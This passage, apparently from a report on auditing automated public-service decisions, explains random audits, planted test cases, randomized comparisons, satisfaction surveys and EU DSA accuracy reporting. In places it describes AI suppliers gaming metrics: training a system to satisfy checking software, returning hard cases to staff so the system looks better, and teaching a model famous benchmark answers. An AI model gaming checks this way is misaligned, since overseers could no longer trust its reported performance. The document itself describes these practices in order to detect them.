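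*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this figure of 700 the effective sample size and uses it to measure what a proxy saves. With the best λ and a large number of unaudited cases, n audits are worth about

n / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of variance that the proxy and the truth have in common. This puts a value on each of the cheap numbers. A decision count adds one for every file, right or wrong, so it saves nothing. In Parikh and Fazlollahi's experiment, satisfaction shared 7.1% of its variance with decision quality. At that level, 400 audits plus a survey that everyone answered would be worth about 431 audits. The approvals of the earlier inattentive reviewer, who caught 8% of errors, would also raise 400 to about 431. Those of the attentive reviewer, who caught 80%, would raise it to about 1,840, but she has to examine every case.

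The method requires auditors to draw their cases at random from the same population as the unaudited cases, and the office to apply the same proxy to both groups. The office shouldn't adjust the software to fit the audited files and then use those same files to correct it. The usual margins of error are unreliable for small samples. If the proxy is uninformative, the office needs as many audits as it would without it, according to the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

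Using a proxy without random audits is riskier than combining the two. In tests on machine learning models, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that the combination beat random audits alone on every dataset, while treating the proxy's answers as the truth gave biased estimates.

An office with 30 benefit schemes may have only a dozen audits for each. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, 2026) uses audits from related tasks to recalibrate each task's proxy. On a large set of human judgements, this substantially narrowed the margins of error when each task had few judgements. With enough data, though, it beats the ordinary method only if the relationship between proxy and truth is curved, because shifting or stretching the proxy's scale gains nothing.

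A supplier could train its system to satisfy the checking software. If the software then marked no decisions as wrong, the office's next audit would still find errors in 10% of files, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 10%. Gaming the software makes it less useful but doesn't bias the estimate as long as the office keeps auditing, because an old correction would no longer work.

### Planting cases with known answers

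An office can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. Let c be the share of planted errors that reviewers reject, and f the share of planted correct decisions that they reject. If they reject a share r of real decisions, the system's error rate is

(r − f) / (c − f).

For example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct decisions will reject 12.5% of the output of a system that is wrong 10% of the time. The formula recovers the error rate as (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%.

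If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimate of c is 80% with a margin of about eight points, so the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 11%, even if r and f were known exactly. The estimate is much less precise when the reviewer is inattentive. If she catches eight of 100 planted errors, the margin is about five points, and a rejection rate of 0.8% could mean that the system is wrong anywhere from 6% to 30% of the time.

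Planted cases also have to resemble real mistakes. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most slips such as swapped digits but missed most errors of substance, so an office that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Staff may learn to recognise planted cases. The office must also make sure no real person is refused or paid because of a planted case.

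The same technique can test a system directly, using invented applications for which the office has worked out the correct outcome. The applications have to stay secret and change regularly. Jung and colleagues found that Arena users had asked 205 times in about three months how many r's are in "strawberry". Developers can easily teach a model the answer to such a well-known question, so a correct reply is only weak evidence that the model can spell.

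Planted cases can change how people read an approval rate. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts became much less reassuring when few testers refused a dangerous command that Anthropic had planted.

### Assigning cases at random

If an office gives simple claims to one system and complicated claims to another, the first will probably look better. Assigning each new claim at random gives both systems the same mix of claims on average. The office can then compare the systems' audited error rates, or their satisfaction scores if it wants to know which system people prefer.

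The number of audits needed depends on how close the systems' error rates are. A few dozen audits would distinguish system A, which is right 96% of the time, from system B, which is right 58% of the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing error rates of 10% and 8% would require about 3,200 audits of each system.

A design that needs fewer audits is possible when both systems can decide the same files and the only answers are to grant or refuse. Whenever the systems disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the office has to audit only the disagreements. Suppose two systems decide 5,000 files and disagree on 300. Auditors find that the first system was right on 200 of these and the second on 100. The first system's error rate is therefore two percentage points lower (100 in 5,000), with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. This comparison took 300 audits instead of 6,400. The design doesn't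 give either system's error rate, because both may be wrong on files where they agree, and it doesn't work for conversations, in which a customer's next message depends on the last answer.

Suppliers can undermine random assignment by handing difficult cases back to staff. If a system returns 20% of its files and the office audits only the rest, the system will look better than it is because the audit leaves out the hard cases. The office should compare all the files it assigned to each system, whoever finished them. People can also distort the comparison before assignment, as developers in METR's second trial did by holding back tasks.

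Random assignment in METR's first trial showed that developers had slowed down, although they reported working faster. The result applied to those developers and their projects, so a buyer should run the trial on its own cases. Jung and colleagues found that model rankings on Arena varied with the type of question.

### Surveying everyone affected

A satisfaction survey should start from a list of everyone who contacted the office, including those it refused and those who gave up. The office draws names at random from each group, then weights each group's answers by the group's size.

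System A, as before, grants 700 applications and refuses 300, and satisfies 90% of successful applicants and 30% of refused ones. If 40% of successful applicants reply to the survey but only 10% of refused ones do, there are 280 replies from the first group and 30 from the second, and 84% of all replies are favourable. Weighting the two groups by their shares of decisions, 70% and 30%, brings the score back to 72%. If another 200 people abandoned their applications, and 10% of them were satisfied, the score for all 1,200 people would be about 62%.

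Weighting doesn't correct for differences between people in the same group who replied and those who didn't, so the office still needs to phone a random sample of the people who didn't reply. With thirty replies from refused applicants, the estimate for that group has a margin of error of 16 points, so the office should contact more of them than their share of all applicants would suggest.

Refused applicants are probably harder to reach than approved ones. In the U.S. Department of Labor's 2024 unemployment audits, 19% of payment cases had no recorded interview with the claimant, compared with 41% to 56% of refusal cases, depending on the kind of refusal. Investigators could usually finish those audits using information from employers and others, but a satisfaction survey needs the claimant's own answers.

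An operator can still distort the results by leaving people off the list, for example by deleting unfinished applications, so the buyer should compile the list from its own phone and website records. The buyer should also report each group's score separately.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Before a contract starts, the buyer and supplier should write down what counts as a case, when a case is closed, and how they will record repeat contacts and people who give up. This takes little more than a few meetings. If a definition has to change, the operator can publish figures under both definitions for several months. If the Social Security Administration had done this when it changed its count of automated calls, readers could have seen how much of the increase was real.

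A supplier should disclose every version it tested and every result, because the best of 27 scores is much weaker evidence than the same score from a single test. Buyers can't easily discover a supplier's private tests, so they should repeat the test themselves on the version they will receive.

Some measures should stay out of contracts and bonuses. Suppose a supplier earns more when satisfaction rises, and the score goes from 72% to 85%. If the share of people who contact the office again about the same problem also rises, from 10% to 18%, the office has reason to suspect the score. If the supplier had also earned a bonus for fewer repeat contacts, it might have made the phone number harder to find. Measures that don't affect pay don't prove that anyone cheated, but they help auditors decide where to look.

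### Laws that require error rates

Some laws require organisations to publish error rates as well as volumes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a standard template with three measures. Accuracy is the share of the software's decisions that are right, precision is the share of its removals that are right, and recall is the share of prohibited posts that it catches.

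*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. The figures are the platforms' own and exclude YouTube's advertisements.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
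| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

The four platforms with the highest accuracy have the four lowest recall figures. If YouTube, for example, calculated all three of its figures from the same posts, then about 10,800 of every million posts broke the rules, and its software caught about 16 of them and wrongly removed two or three others. Software that removed nothing would also have been right 98.9% of the time.

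The figures don't show which platform moderates best, because each company has its own rules and mix of posts. The template's instructions also don't prescribe how to sample posts or who decides the right answer, although they call for companies to justify their indicators. Compliance was uneven. Only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official languages, and Pinterest reported none by language.

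The law also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, which lets outsiders check the totals. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements, but the database contained only 170,000 of them. Facebook's two totals differed by about 7%. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) nonetheless gave comparing the volume of decisions across platforms as its example of how people could use the new reports.

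American agencies have to estimate improper payments. The rate for traditional Medicare fell from 7.66% in fiscal 2024 to 6.55% in fiscal 2025, according to *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* in Becker's Hospital Review. The figure includes underpayments and payments with too little documentation, so it is not a rate of fraud or unnecessary treatment.

The American rule on prior authorization requires less, since insurers don't have to publish the number of requests or the share of denials that were wrong. Without the number of requests, insurers are harder to compare, because those handling more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share, according to an earlier KFF analysis cited in *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* from Becker's Payer Issues.

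### When experts disagree

An audit needs a right answer, and experts may disagree about what it is. An office can measure the disagreement by having two auditors decide some of the same files independently. Suppose each of them finds errors in 40 of 400 decisions, but they agree on only 20 of those. They give the same verdict on 360 files, or 90%, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each marked 10% of files at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, is

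(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

well below any of Caban's proposed minimums. Caban notes that Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two people judge every case. Fleiss' kappa allows different people to judge different cases, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows the number of judges to vary. Of 55 papers on testing AI agents that he surveyed, 26 reported no statistic of this kind.

The office should report the auditors' disagreement, which an average would hide. In the example, both auditors found an error in the same 5% of decisions, and at least one found an error in 15%. The error rate is therefore between 5% and 15%, depending on whose judgement the office accepts, and more audits wouldn't narrow this range.

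The remedy depends on why the auditors disagree. If one of them missed a payslip, a third auditor can settle it. If they read a rule differently, the office has to clarify the rule and shouldn't blame the system for choosing one reasonable reading. On questions of judgement, such as whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job, the office could count a decision as wrong only if neither auditor would defend it, and separately check whether the system disagrees with each auditor more often than the auditors disagree with each other.

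The office should apply whichever rule it chooses equally to grants and refusals. The U.S. Department of Labor doesn't quite do this. If an appeals body reverses investigators' finding of an overpayment and the investigators still disagree, the department leaves the case out of its overpayment rate. In the equivalent dispute over a refusal, it counts the refusal as improper. Its error rates for payments and refusals are therefore not strictly comparable. The department also warns against comparing states' payment error rates, because no two states have identical rules.

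### Matching each metric to a use

The table lists uses for which each metric is defensible, provided the organisation also makes the check in the last column. If a supplier's pay depends on one of these metrics, the buyer also needs regular random audits that the supplier does not conduct and cannot predict.

| Metric | Defensible use | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision count | Tracking workload and backlogs | Fixed definitions, with separate counts of repeat contacts and people who gave up |
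| Grant rate | Noticing sudden changes in one system | Separate random audits of grants and refusals; random assignment before comparing systems |
| Reviewer acceptance rate | Estimating a system's error rate | Planted cases, or blind review of a random sample |
| Satisfaction score | Judging courtesy, clarity and results that users can see for themselves | A random sample of everyone affected, with scores reported by outcome |
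| Overturn rate | Finding kinds of mistakes to correct | A random audit that includes decisions nobody appealed |
| Preference leaderboard | Drawing up a shortlist for tasks that users can judge | Margins of error, disclosure of every variant tested, and a trial on the buyer's own cases |
| Automated checker's score | Reducing the number of audits needed | A correction from new random audits in each period |
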